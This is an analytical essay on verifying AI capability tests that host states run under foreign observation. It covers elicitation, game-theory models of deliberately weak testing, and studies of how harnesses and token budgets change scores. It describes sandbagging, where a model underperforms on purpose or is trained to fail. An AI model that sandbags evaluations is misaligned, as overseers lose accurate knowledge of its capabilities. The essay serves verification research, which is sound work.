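# Host-Run AI Capability Tests Under Foreign Observation and the Problem of Weak Effort

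## What a host-run test under foreign observation is

A host-run capability test under foreign observation is a proposed way for one country to check what another country's AI models can do. The *host state*, where the model was developed, runs the test with its own staff on its own machines. Foreign officials or experts, the *observers*, watch but do not handle the model. The test would serve an international agreement that imposes duties on developers of dangerous models. Once a model reaches a stated level of skill at, say, breaking into computer networks, its developer would have to guard it better, delay its release or stop training a successor. That level is the *capability trigger*. The host runs the test and would usually prefer a score below the trigger, so the observers have to decide how far to believe the result.

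No such arrangement appears to exist as of early December 2026. The idea belongs to a small literature on how states could verify AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts it forward briefly as one option among many. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They drew on earlier writing and talks with experts, not on experiments. An agreement could instead limit the computing power used to train a model, but Scher and Thiergart regard tests as a more direct measure of progress. They also think tests could calm a race by letting each side see that the other is moving slowly.

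### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's first answer is a poor guide to its skill. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, by rewording the request, giving the model tools, letting it try many times or training it further. *Fine-tuning* is this further training of a finished model on chosen tasks or data. In *red-teaming*, people act like attackers and try to make a model do what it should not, for instance by talking it out of a refusal.

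As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agreement's duties take effect when a model solves at least 10 of 20 exercises in breaking into practice networks. The testers type each exercise into the model once, in plain words, and it solves 2. Some of the failures are refusals; in others, the model describes a sound attack but never issues the commands. With a command line and ten attempts at each exercise, it solves 7. The testers then fine-tune it on a few hundred solved exercises of the same kind, and it solves 13. All three counts are accurate, but only the last is high enough to trigger the duties.

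For an agreement, a skill that a little training brings out should count as something the model can do, even if the final round taught the model that skill. A thief who copied the model could run the same training cheaply, and so could the developer after the observers left. The parties would have to write down how much training counts as "a little".

Let S be the model's test score, C the score it would reach under the best possible elicitation, and T the trigger. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, S cannot exceed C, so a score at or above T shows that C is also at or above T. A score below T does not show whether C is below T, which is what the observers want to know. *Under-elicitation* is elicitation that, intentionally or not, leaves the measured capability below what the model can do. In the example, stopping after the first round would give S = 2 for a model whose C is at least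 13.

### The steps, and what observers see

No agreement yet lays down a procedure, but any test of this kind would have to go through roughly the following steps.

The host first declares which model is being tested. The observers get this declaration and, at best, a digital fingerprint of the model's files, but not the files themselves. They can compare the fingerprint with that of the model in use elsewhere. The danger at this stage is that the two models differ. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report mentions the possibility of sneaking a weaker model into the evaluation. Scher and Thiergart also point out that, even without bad intent, developers often change a model between the outside tests and its release.

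Next the two sides agree on the tasks, the threshold, and the rules, including how many attempts are allowed, which tools can be used, and whether the testers may fine-tune the model. This is the most open step, since the parties negotiate it face to face. If the host's engineers know the final questions in advance, they can train the model to fail on those, so the observers would want to withhold the final questions and let the engineers practise on similar ones. Once the host has seen the questions, it also knows something about what the other side considers dangerous.

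The next step, elicitation, is probably the longest. The host's engineers write prompts, build tools, assemble training data, train the model, look at the results and try again. Observers can count people and hours, see that chips are running, and perhaps look at screens. But the code and data are the host's secrets, and watching the engineers doesn't reveal what they left undone, such as using a better training recipe or involving a specialist who was on leave. An observer would need to know the host's best methods to notice that the host had held them back. An observer from a country with a strong AI industry can compare the work with practice at home, but a detailed complaint would reveal some of that practice to the host.

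Scoring is easier for observers to follow. If an exercise ends in something checkable, such as a file copied from a locked practice server, they can confirm each pass and failure themselves. When a specialist has to grade the answer, such as a written plan for growing a virus, the observers would need to read it, and the host may not want foreigners to take such a text home.

Finally, the host reports a score, describes its methods and declares whether the model has reached the trigger. The observers can certify what they saw. In the example, they could truthfully certify that the model solved 2 of the 20 exercises in front of them, but their government would learn nothing about the 13 from that.

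### Why the host keeps the model and its rival agrees to watch

A test by the rival's own experts would remove much of this trouble, but the host has to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. The host's elicitation methods are sensitive too, because the prompts, tools and training data that draw out a skill in a test can also make the model more useful in ordinary work or in war. Governments in a close race are unlikely to give away either. VOA (Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster) reported in the autumn of 2026 that Donald Trump has made clear he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

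Without an observed test, a rival would have to rely on other evidence. A self-report from the host is easy to arrange, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to give "very little confidence" on its own. Intelligence services can look for signs that the host's economy or army is using far more capable models, but Scher and Thiergart think two of the main uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and the development of more AI, may be hard to detect. They also list stealing the model and testing it at home as an option, though a treaty could hardly provide for that. Observers in the room can at least establish that a test took place, which tasks it included, and how much visible work was done.

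In the long run, Scher and Thiergart would prefer to rely on technology rather than visiting observers. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could in principle put one government's questions to another government's model without either side reading the other's material. In 2024 they were unsure whether existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even with better chips, a protected environment would suit a fixed list of questions better than good elicitation, which involves trying something, looking at the result and often retraining the model. It would be complicated to specify in advance which code the parties approve for that work and what the evaluators may see. For such open-ended tests, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors working in a data centre that both sides trust. More speculatively,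 they imagine an "evaluations bot", a jointly built AI system that could do the fine-tuning where neither side trusts the other's people to do it.

### The right model, a secure process, an effective test

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for an evaluation between states. The parties need confidence that the model under test is the model of interest. The developer and the evaluator each have to protect their secrets, such as the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions. The test also has to be effective, meaning it measures what the parties want to know.

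They regard the first two conditions mostly as narrow engineering problems, nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, though not on hardware that a hostile state might attack. They expect effectiveness to require lengthy scientific work. Evaluators have trouble knowing what to test for, building the tests and drawing out a model's full capabilities.

Scher and Thiergart propose observers as a security measure. Where protected chips are not available, international inspectors could watch the evaluations alongside the main researchers, which would improve on self-reports. But inspectors need enough access to be sure that the host is testing the right model, and any access is a security risk. This concern is fair, but it covers only the first two conditions, the identity of the model and secrecy. Observation helps with the first and makes the second harder to maintain. It does little for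 effectiveness unless the observers can also judge the quality of the work they see. Scher and Thiergart write that outside evaluations now rest almost entirely on trust that the developers are not acting as adversaries, which rival states could not assume of each other.

They list a separate mechanism for effectiveness, which they call proof of sufficient capability elicitation. It would show that a capability test gives a reliable result even when the developers, or the model itself, are underperforming on purpose. They suggest that it may require proof of what training and what runs of the model took place, and they warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. This warning is an expert judgement rather than a proven result. A possible reason for it is that proving sufficient elicitation means proving an upper limit on C, the best score that anyone could get out of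 the model, and a new elicitation technique may exceed that limit.

MIRI thought in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed frontier AI development. Later tests could benefit from that, but the first tests under an agreement would have to rely on the evaluation science available at the time.

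### Three causes of a low score

A score below the trigger may be correct. In that case, the model's capability C is below T, and more work by the testers would not raise S to T.

It may also come from weak effort by the testers, much of which can be innocent. Scher and Thiergart list several reasons why evaluators miss a model's highest capability, including a lack of resources or access, elicitation techniques that nobody has discovered yet, and developers who underperform on purpose. These cases can look much the same to observers, since a team that does not know a better method and a team that deliberately leaves it out both run the test without it.

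The remaining cause is *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance by the model. The host's engineers may have trained it to fail on certain tasks, or it may underperform strategically, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Scher and Thiergart apply the word to both developers and models, but it is better to use it only for models, to keep it distinct from weak effort. Weak effort shows up in staffing, hours and choice of methods during the test, so closer observation has some chance of catching it. Sandbagging is in the model's weights, so a host could send its best people, follow every rule and let the observers watch the whole test, yet use a model that its engineers had trained to fail a month earlier.

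More work on the model only partly helps to tell these causes apart. The score should rise if the testers had been slack and stay the same if the model lacks the capability. But a sandbagging model's score may also stay the same however much the testers prompt it, which makes it look just like a model that cannot do the task. Only experiments can show whether further training overcomes the sandbagging. The causes can also combine, as when a half-hearted team fails to notice that the model is sandbagging.

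### US–China talks on testing

The closest diplomacy has come to the subject is a series of talks between the United States and China in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported around the time of the Beijing summit in May that the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. That is different from the two countries checking on each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

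In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, gives the same account. Bessent also spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, and said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

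An exchange of practices is much less than an observed test, because it covers methods in general and no particular model, threshold or duty depends on it. It might still help observers later, since a shared account of how each side tests its models would give them a standard for judging the host's effort. The analysts VOA interviewed before the November summit did not expect even technical cooperation, only perhaps a mechanism for the two sides to notify each other of incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

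The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent returned with an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and quoted Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

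The two governments have otherwise been in frequent contact. Their military officials met in Shanghai the same week to discuss unsafe encounters, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi would meet within days for the fourth time that year. By then, there was no public sign that either government had offered to let the other's experts watch a test of one of its models.

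## What theory predicts when the tester gains from a low score

A host that tests its own model supplies the evidence and has a stake in the result. Economists have studied this situation in drug trials, car emissions and the sale of goods of unknown quality, and game theorists have studied it in arms control since the 1960s. Their results apply only partly to AI tests, because many of them depend on powers that regulators or courts have at home but observers lack in a rival's country.

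### What the host stands to lose and gain

Let L be what the host government loses when its model crosses the capability trigger. It takes on the duties that follow, gives up part of its lead, and officially reveals to its rival what the model can do. L depends a good deal on what the host believes about the race. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) finds it plausible that two rivals would want to warn each other of large training runs if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader who does expect a monopoly has little reason to take part. Daley is writing about chip monitoring, not capability tests, but the same belief would raise L, so the more decisive a government thinks a capability is, the more it gains by failing to find it.

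Let P be what the host loses if observers catch its testers holding back. Daley mentions tighter inspection and the suspension of market access as possible penalties, and the rival could also stop keeping its side of the agreement. P is less certain than L. The duties follow from the test score, but the host incurs P only if someone shows that a team did less than it could have and a government is willing to start a dispute over it.

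Some motives favor full effort. A high score brings prestige, and a rival that believes the host can break into its networks may behave more carefully. Neither motive is very strong here, because a developer can win prestige on public benchmarks, which trigger no duties, and a rival's suspicion may deter it nearly as well as a certified score would. A wide gap between the developer's public claims and the official result would at least give observers a reason to ask questions. The host's own need to know the risk seems a stronger motive. If a model can help an amateur grow a virus, the host's citizens are in danger too, and a government that tests badly may find this out late.

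### What to conclude from a failed test

Suppose observers initially put the probability that the model has the capability at 0.4. If it does, a tester who makes an honest effort would find it with probability 0.9, and one who makes a weak effort with probability 0.3. A model without the capability always fails. These numbers are invented, and we would need experiments to measure how much a tester's effort affects real scores.

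Picture 1,000 such models, of which 400 have the capability. Under honest effort, 40 of the 400 slip through and fail together with the 600 that lack it. After a failed test the probability of the capability is therefore 40 in 640, about 6%. Under weak effort 280 slip through, and the probability is 280 in 880, or 32%. If observers think honest and weak effort equally likely, 160 slip through, which gives 160 in 760, or 21%. In general, with a starting probability p and a chance m that the test misses a capability that is there, the probability after a failed test is

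pm / (pm + 1 − p).

A sham test has m = 1 and leaves the observers at the 40% they started with. The weak test leaves them at 32%, which is not much better.

Governments have to decide how low the probability must be. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement about how much remaining risk to accept. If a government wanted the probability below 10%, the test would have to find the capability at least five times in six, and observers could allow at most a one-in-nine chance that a host with something to hide had made a weak effort. Observers would therefore have to be fairly sure of the host's effort before a low score was much use to them.

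This calculation depends only on the effort of hosts whose models have the capability, because a model without it fails however hard the testers work. A host with a harmless model loses nothing by testing it diligently in front of foreign observers, so observers who have watched several such tests have learned little about how the same host would test a dangerous model.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a model that could explain figures like 0.9 and 0.3. They place all dangers on one scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. As with S and C, a test result is then only a lower bound. The chance of missing a crossed threshold is exp(−A), where A is the sensitivity added up over every level between the threshold and the model's true level. Detection of 0.9 requires A of about 2.3 and detection of 0.3 only about 0.36,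 so the weak effort in the example is equivalent to cutting the tests' sensitivity to less than a sixth. The formula also implies that even good tests can easily miss a model barely past the threshold, because the sensitivity is added up over only a short range. Bova, Di Stefano and Han consider how competition between AI companies can leave testing short of resources, but they do not model a tester who can lower the sensitivity on the day of the test, as the host can.

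### When weak effort pays

Take a host that knows its model has the capability. With honest effort it expects to lose 0.9L. With weak effort it expects to lose 0.3L through the trigger and cP through the penalty, where c is the chance that observers catch the slackness. Weak effort pays when

0.6 × L > c × P.

The left side is the fall in detection times the loss from the trigger. If the penalty is twice the loss, observers must catch slackness more than 30% of the time (c > 0.3) to deter it. If the penalty equals the loss, they must catch it more than 60% of the time. If the penalty is half the loss, c would have to exceed 1, so even observers who always caught slackness could not deter it.

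Observers will also accuse some honest teams by mistake. If they do so with probability f, an honest host also faces an expected penalty of fP, and the condition becomes 0.6L > (c − f)P. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two rates. If observers accuse 40% of slack teams and 25% of honest ones, the difference is only 15 percentage points, half the 30 that the example needs. Such frequent false accusations also give honest governments a reason to stay out of the agreement.

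The host could also cut its effort only slightly, so that detection falls from 0.9 to 0.7 instead of 0.3. It saves only 0.2L, but with the same penalty it still gains unless observers catch it at least 10% of the time. A missing specialist or a fine-tuning run that ended a day early may be very hard to catch even that often. To deter any slackening, the condition has to hold for small cuts in effort as well as large ones.

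Observers might prefer to demand a proper repeat of the test instead of a penalty. A repeat alone would not deter a host that knows what its model can do, because the host would face the same expected loss as an honest one (0.9L) if caught and would come out ahead if not. Adding a repeat to a penalty of twice the loss would lower the catch rate needed for deterrence from 30% to about 23%.

Some slack testing will come to light only after a model is released, when users find capabilities that the official testers did not find. This adds to c, but less than one might hope, because a late discovery proves only that the capability was there. The host can always reply that nobody knew the technique at the time.

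### Private rehearsal

The host can learn how risky its model is in private, so its need to know the risk doesn't give it a reason to test honestly in front of observers. Before the observers arrive, its engineers can test the model at full effort and report the true result to their own government. They can then run a deliberately weaker official test. The private test costs about as much as one good test, which a careful developer would want anyway. It does leave evidence, such as engineers who know the real score and chip time that somebody has to explain.

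Rehearsal also makes deterrence harder, because afterwards the hosts with harmless models work hard and the others know exactly what they would gain from weak effort. A host that has not tested in private has only a 0.4 chance of having anything to hide. Weak effort saves it 0.4 × 0.6L, or 0.24L, on average, and it risks the penalty even if its model is harmless. With a penalty of twice the loss, a catch rate of 12% is enough to deter it. The required rate is lower if the official test is the host's only way to learn the risk.

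| Penalty, as a multiple of the loss from the trigger | Catch rate needed without rehearsal | Catch rate needed after rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | Out of reach |
| 1 | 24% | 60% |
| 2 | 12% | 30% |
| 6 | 4% | 10% |

Putting all testing under observation can backfire, as Herresthal (2020) shows in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A company tests a product and a regulator decides whether to approve it. Both want a safe product approved and an unsafe one rejected, but the company would accept a lower chance of safety. Suppose the company wants approval if the chance of safety is at least 30%, the regulator requires 70%, and both initially put the chance at 80%. The company can run up to three tests, each correct 70% of the time. One bad result would lower the chance of safety to 63%, at which the regulator would refuse approval but the company would still want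 to sell. If the regulator sees every result, the company does best not to test at all, and the product goes to market at 80%. If the company can test in private, it will, and three bad results would lower the chance to 24%, at which the company itself would withdraw the product, so the regulator is better off in this case if it doesn't observe the tests.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government that privately found its model dangerous even by its own looser standard might lock the model up voluntarily. Observers would benefit from a rehearsal they never saw. But this works only if the two governments agree about the extreme cases, and a host that regards the capability as a weapon may want it more the stronger it is. Herresthal also assumes that the company can hide results but not forge them. The host produces the official low score by putting less effort into the test, which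 is neither hiding a result nor exactly forging one.

A host that already knows the answer when the official test begins is closer to the tested party in a model by Janssen, which Herresthal summarises. That party is perfectly informed from the start, and the decision-maker never does worse by observing the tests. This somewhat supports sending observers even where a rehearsal is likely, though Janssen's tested party draws its results from a given test and cannot make the test weaker.

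### Hidden research and the duty to disclose

A party can be worse off when others cannot see how much effort it made. In *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, Henry (2009) considers a biased sender, such as a drug company, that chooses how much costly research to do and then shows a receiver some or all of the results. The receiver can check any result it sees but does not know how much research the sender did. Henry finds that the sender discloses all its results, but does more research and ends up worse off than it would if the receiver could see how much it did.

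If the receiver believes the company ran 14 trials, but the company ran only 10 and shows its 7 good results, the receiver counts the 7 results it doesn't see as bad. To offset this suspicion, the company has to run more trials. Once it has run as many as the receiver expects, it gains nothing by hiding any, because the receiver treats a missing result as a bad one. The extra research can be good for society, so a rule that forces companies to disclose all results can do harm. Henry also identifies cases where the sender does withhold evidence, and such rules look better in those cases.

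Observers cannot rely on the same pressure. Henry's sender needs good news and can get it only through research, but the host's good news is that the testers found nothing, and more research can only spoil that. The host loses nothing by staying silent about a method it did not try, unless the agreement shifts the burden of proof so that duties apply until the host has shown that it looked hard. The receiver in Henry's theory can also make a fair guess at how many trials a company would run, whereas observers may have little idea how much elicitation the host is capable of.

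Disclosure duties raise a related problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. Each firm knows what the research would cost, but consumers know neither the harm nor whether the firm has researched it. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news keeps quiet, and consumers cannot tell it from a firm that did no research. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that does the research must publish what it finds.

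Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm earns 10 if consumers know its product is safe and 2 if they know it is harmful, and that the two cases are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has not checked its product earns, say, 5. Checking raises its average earnings to 6, so the information is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers suspect a silent firm, so it earns only 4. A firm that checks earns 10 if the product is safe and stays silent and earns 4 if it is not. Its average is 7, so the information is worth 3. Polinsky and Shavell prove that information is always worth more to the firm under the voluntary rule, so more firms check. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms find but leads fewer of them to check.

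A capability trigger is a disclosure duty with heavy consequences, so it should discourage official testing in the same way. As a remedy, Polinsky and Shavell mention having the government regulate the research too. If it could do that perfectly, mandatory disclosure would be the better rule, but they doubt that regulators know enough. They note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Observers would be even less able to regulate testing well, because they do not know the host's best methods.

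Their argument for mandatory disclosure also depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has the information. They justify this by the state's power to compel testimony under oath and to issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions. They assume that a private auditor, who lacks these powers, could not certify a firm's ignorance. Foreign observers are much more like the auditor. They cannot question the host's engineers under oath about a rehearsal, and the government that could do so is the one hiding it.

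Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, also weaken the case for a plain duty to disclose. Shavell had shown that mandatory disclosure leads to the best outcome when buyer and seller know equally little before the seller investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat show that it no longer does so when the seller knows more from the start, as a developer does after using its model every day for months.

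### Tests that the tested party can falsify

Carmakers have already manipulated tests on a large scale, as observers would fear a host might do. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that cleaned up the exhaust during official tests but not on the road. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use defeat devices as their leading example. They also note that US carmakers run most emissions tests in their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and does some testing of its own. This is the closest of their examples to a host-run test, except that the agency can also test cars itself.

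The designer announces a test and sticks to it. The tested party wants approval whatever the truth is, and it can secretly change what goes into the test, though bigger lies are harder. The best test uses a stricter standard than the one the designer cares about. Suppose the parties to an AI agreement worry about models that can solve at least 10 of 20 exercises. They would set the trigger lower, at perhaps 6. A host whose model can solve 7 would hold back slightly to stay under it, which does no harm, while a host whose model can solve 13 would need a much bigger lie. When lying is hard enough, such a test sorts everyone correctly. When it is easier, the designer has to approve some bad cases, because a party that might be approved without cheating has less reason to cheat. When it is very easy, the designer also rejects some good cases.

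The assumption that larger lies cost more fails for host-run tests. In the earlier example, the host can lower the model's score from 13 solved exercises to 2 by stopping before the fine-tuning, which saves money, so the larger lie is cheaper. Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider the case where lying costs nothing, and there a test can give useful information only if some technology detects falsification. A lower trigger would therefore help against errors and mild slackness, but a host willing to stop at the first round would pass under almost any trigger.

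Longer or sharper testing does not always reveal more. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation, chooses at each moment how to test him, and cannot commit to a plan. A bad worker can pass for a good one by paying a running cost. Sharper tests give him more reason to pay it, and past some point he starts to imitate the good worker and the employer learns nothing. If imitation costs little and waiting costs a lot, she does best to hire or fire at once on what she already believes.

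In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, an employer can test for proof that a worker is good or for proof that he is bad. Observers of a capability test can look only for bad news, because the only proof available is a high score showing that the model has a dangerous capability. Cetemen and Dilmé find that testing only for bad news is worthwhile only when imitating a good worker is burdensome enough for a bad one. A host with a dangerous model can imitate one with a harmless model by working less, so their result implies that observers might as well rely on their prior beliefs. I would not treat this as a forecast, because the employer in the model sees only test results, while observers also see some of the host's work. It does suggest that spending money on penalizing weak effort or making it visible would do more good than spending it on harder questions.

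### Paying for effort that nobody sees

*The importance of being honest* (Klein, 2016) examines how to give someone proper incentives to explore whether a hypothesis is true. The person can shirk, and then never proves it, or use a known technique to fake a success. The host is also tempted to shirk. The simplest incentive an agreement could offer is a reward for a genuine success, but that is hard here because success for the host means crossing the trigger. The nearest alternative would be to make L smaller for a host that finds and reports the capability itself, for example through lighter duties or help with security. If L fell by half and P stayed the same, the catch rate needed in the example would fall from 30% to 15%. The drawback is weaker protection against a model that everyone now knows to be dangerous.

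In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) ask what an evaluator can do when they see only results and not the effort behind them. Their example is a teacher who wants students to study, but sees only their test and homework marks and knows they can also cheat. They show that if any reasonable grading rule gets the students to study, a simple weighted sum of the marks will too. The weighted sum fails when students can get better marks by shifting effort from studying to cheating.

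Their students want high marks, and more effort never lowers a mark. The host wants a low score and gets it most easily by doing nothing, so no weighting of the scores will make the host try harder. The agreement would have to count something other than scores, such as staff hours or chip time. But then the host, like the cheating students, can put its effort into whatever raises the count most easily, for example by spending many hours on dull prompting and doing none of the fine-tuning that matters.

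### Inspection games

Game theorists have worked on the observers' side of the problem since the Cold War. Their inspection games set an inspector with limited resources against a party that may want to break a rule in secret. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces these games to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the early 1960s. In arms control, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the aim is to find an inspection scheme that makes legal behaviour the better choice.

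The simplest game usually has no stable outcome in which either side always does the same thing. Suppose a close audit of a test's records catches slacking half the time, and the penalty is again twice the loss. Observers then have to audit 60% of tests to reach the 30% catch rate. But if the host never slacks, the audits seem wasteful and the observers cut them back, so the host gains from slacking again. In the stable outcome, the observers audit about 60% of tests, and the host slacks just often enough to make the audits worth their cost. If an audit costs the observers 1 and exposing a slack test is worth 10 to them, the host slacks in 20% of tests.

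The observers can improve on this by committing in advance. Maschler called this inspector leadership, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) applies it to an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period, against an opponent who can count them. If the inspector can commit to the probability of each visit, the other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain. For host-run tests, a treaty could fix the share of tests that get a close audit, so that the observers are not tempted to save money by auditing less in a friendly year. I think this is the most usable result in the literature, because the two parties can agree on it without trusting each other.

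Inspection is less powerful in a host-run test than in *Recursive Inspection Games*, where an inspector who visits at the moment of a violation discovers it and the game ends. Observers of a host-run test are in the room throughout but may still miss the violation, because it consists of work that nobody did. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) does cover inspectees who manipulate the data they report, with material accountancy as one of two main cases. But inspectors of nuclear material can compare what went into a plant with what came out and look for a shortfall. Observers cannot make a similar comparison for elicitation, because nobody knows in advance how much capability the model contains. Committing to audits therefore helps only as far as an audit can tell slack work from honest work.

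Most of these theories also assume that whoever receives the evidence draws the right conclusion from it. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment, tested a game in which a researcher can secretly select a sample to win an evaluator's approval. Participants playing researchers manipulated much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. A government that can do the arithmetic above may still give a low score too much or too little credit.

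## Experiments on effort and hidden capability

The worked example assumed that an honest tester finds a capability nine times in ten and a slack one three times in ten. Since 2025, researchers have published results from testing the same model in different ways, and some of the differences are just as wide. Other researchers have hidden capabilities in models and then tried to find them. They could often restore a hidden capability without being able to prove that anyone had hidden it.

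### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, published results on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

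With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
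|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Reasoning effort mattered a good deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other. The better harness was cheaper at every effort level, and the most expensive of the twelve runs produced the second-lowest score. Observers who judged effort by money spent would have ranked the runs in nearly the reverse order.

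ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because testing every company's model the same way makes scores comparable. A host could give the same reason for choosing a plain harness in an official test, and observers would find it hard to argue that the choice showed weak effort.

OpenAI had met the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games, which puzzled its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They looked through its attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and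 the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI tracked down the fault because it wanted a higher score. A host that wanted a low score would have reason to leave the two settings alone, and observers would see only a model playing badly.

### Token budgets

Models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on one attempt. A low cap can stop the model before it finishes. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported with the security firm Irregular that the usual caps had become too low for hacking exercises. Extra tokens had rarely helped older models, which tended to lose track of what they were doing, but newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual cap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about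 8% of the exercises only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. For the most capable models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If an agreement set its trigger at 8 hours, the cap alone would determine whether such a model crossed it. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

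The money involved is small for a government. At the 50-million-token cap in the March study, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,600. Cost would therefore be a weak reason for a host to stop at 2.5 million tokens, though the host could point out that AISI has used the lower cap to track progress over time. Without that cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what models can do, and accepts this so that it can compare models.

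Larger token budgets may improve hacking more than most other skills. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks from other fields with far more tokens than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. Gains on both benchmarks varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which grades medical advice, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

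The testers also let the models submit answers repeatedly, which raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. The gain depended partly on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. The parties to an agreement would have to decide which is the fairer test. An intruder often learns at once whether a stolen password works, so a hacking test without feedback would understate the danger. By contrast, someone growing a virus may wait days to learn whether a step succeeded.

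Gains on different benchmarks can only be compared roughly, but letting a model remember its earlier reasoning and giving it a large budget have raised scores the most in these studies. Neither requires exceptional engineering skill. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. Observers can learn in advance what these settings are and ask about them, but a host can lose much of a model's score through one line in a configuration file.

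### What a plateau would prove

If returns to effort levelled off, observers could stop testing once more effort added nothing. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

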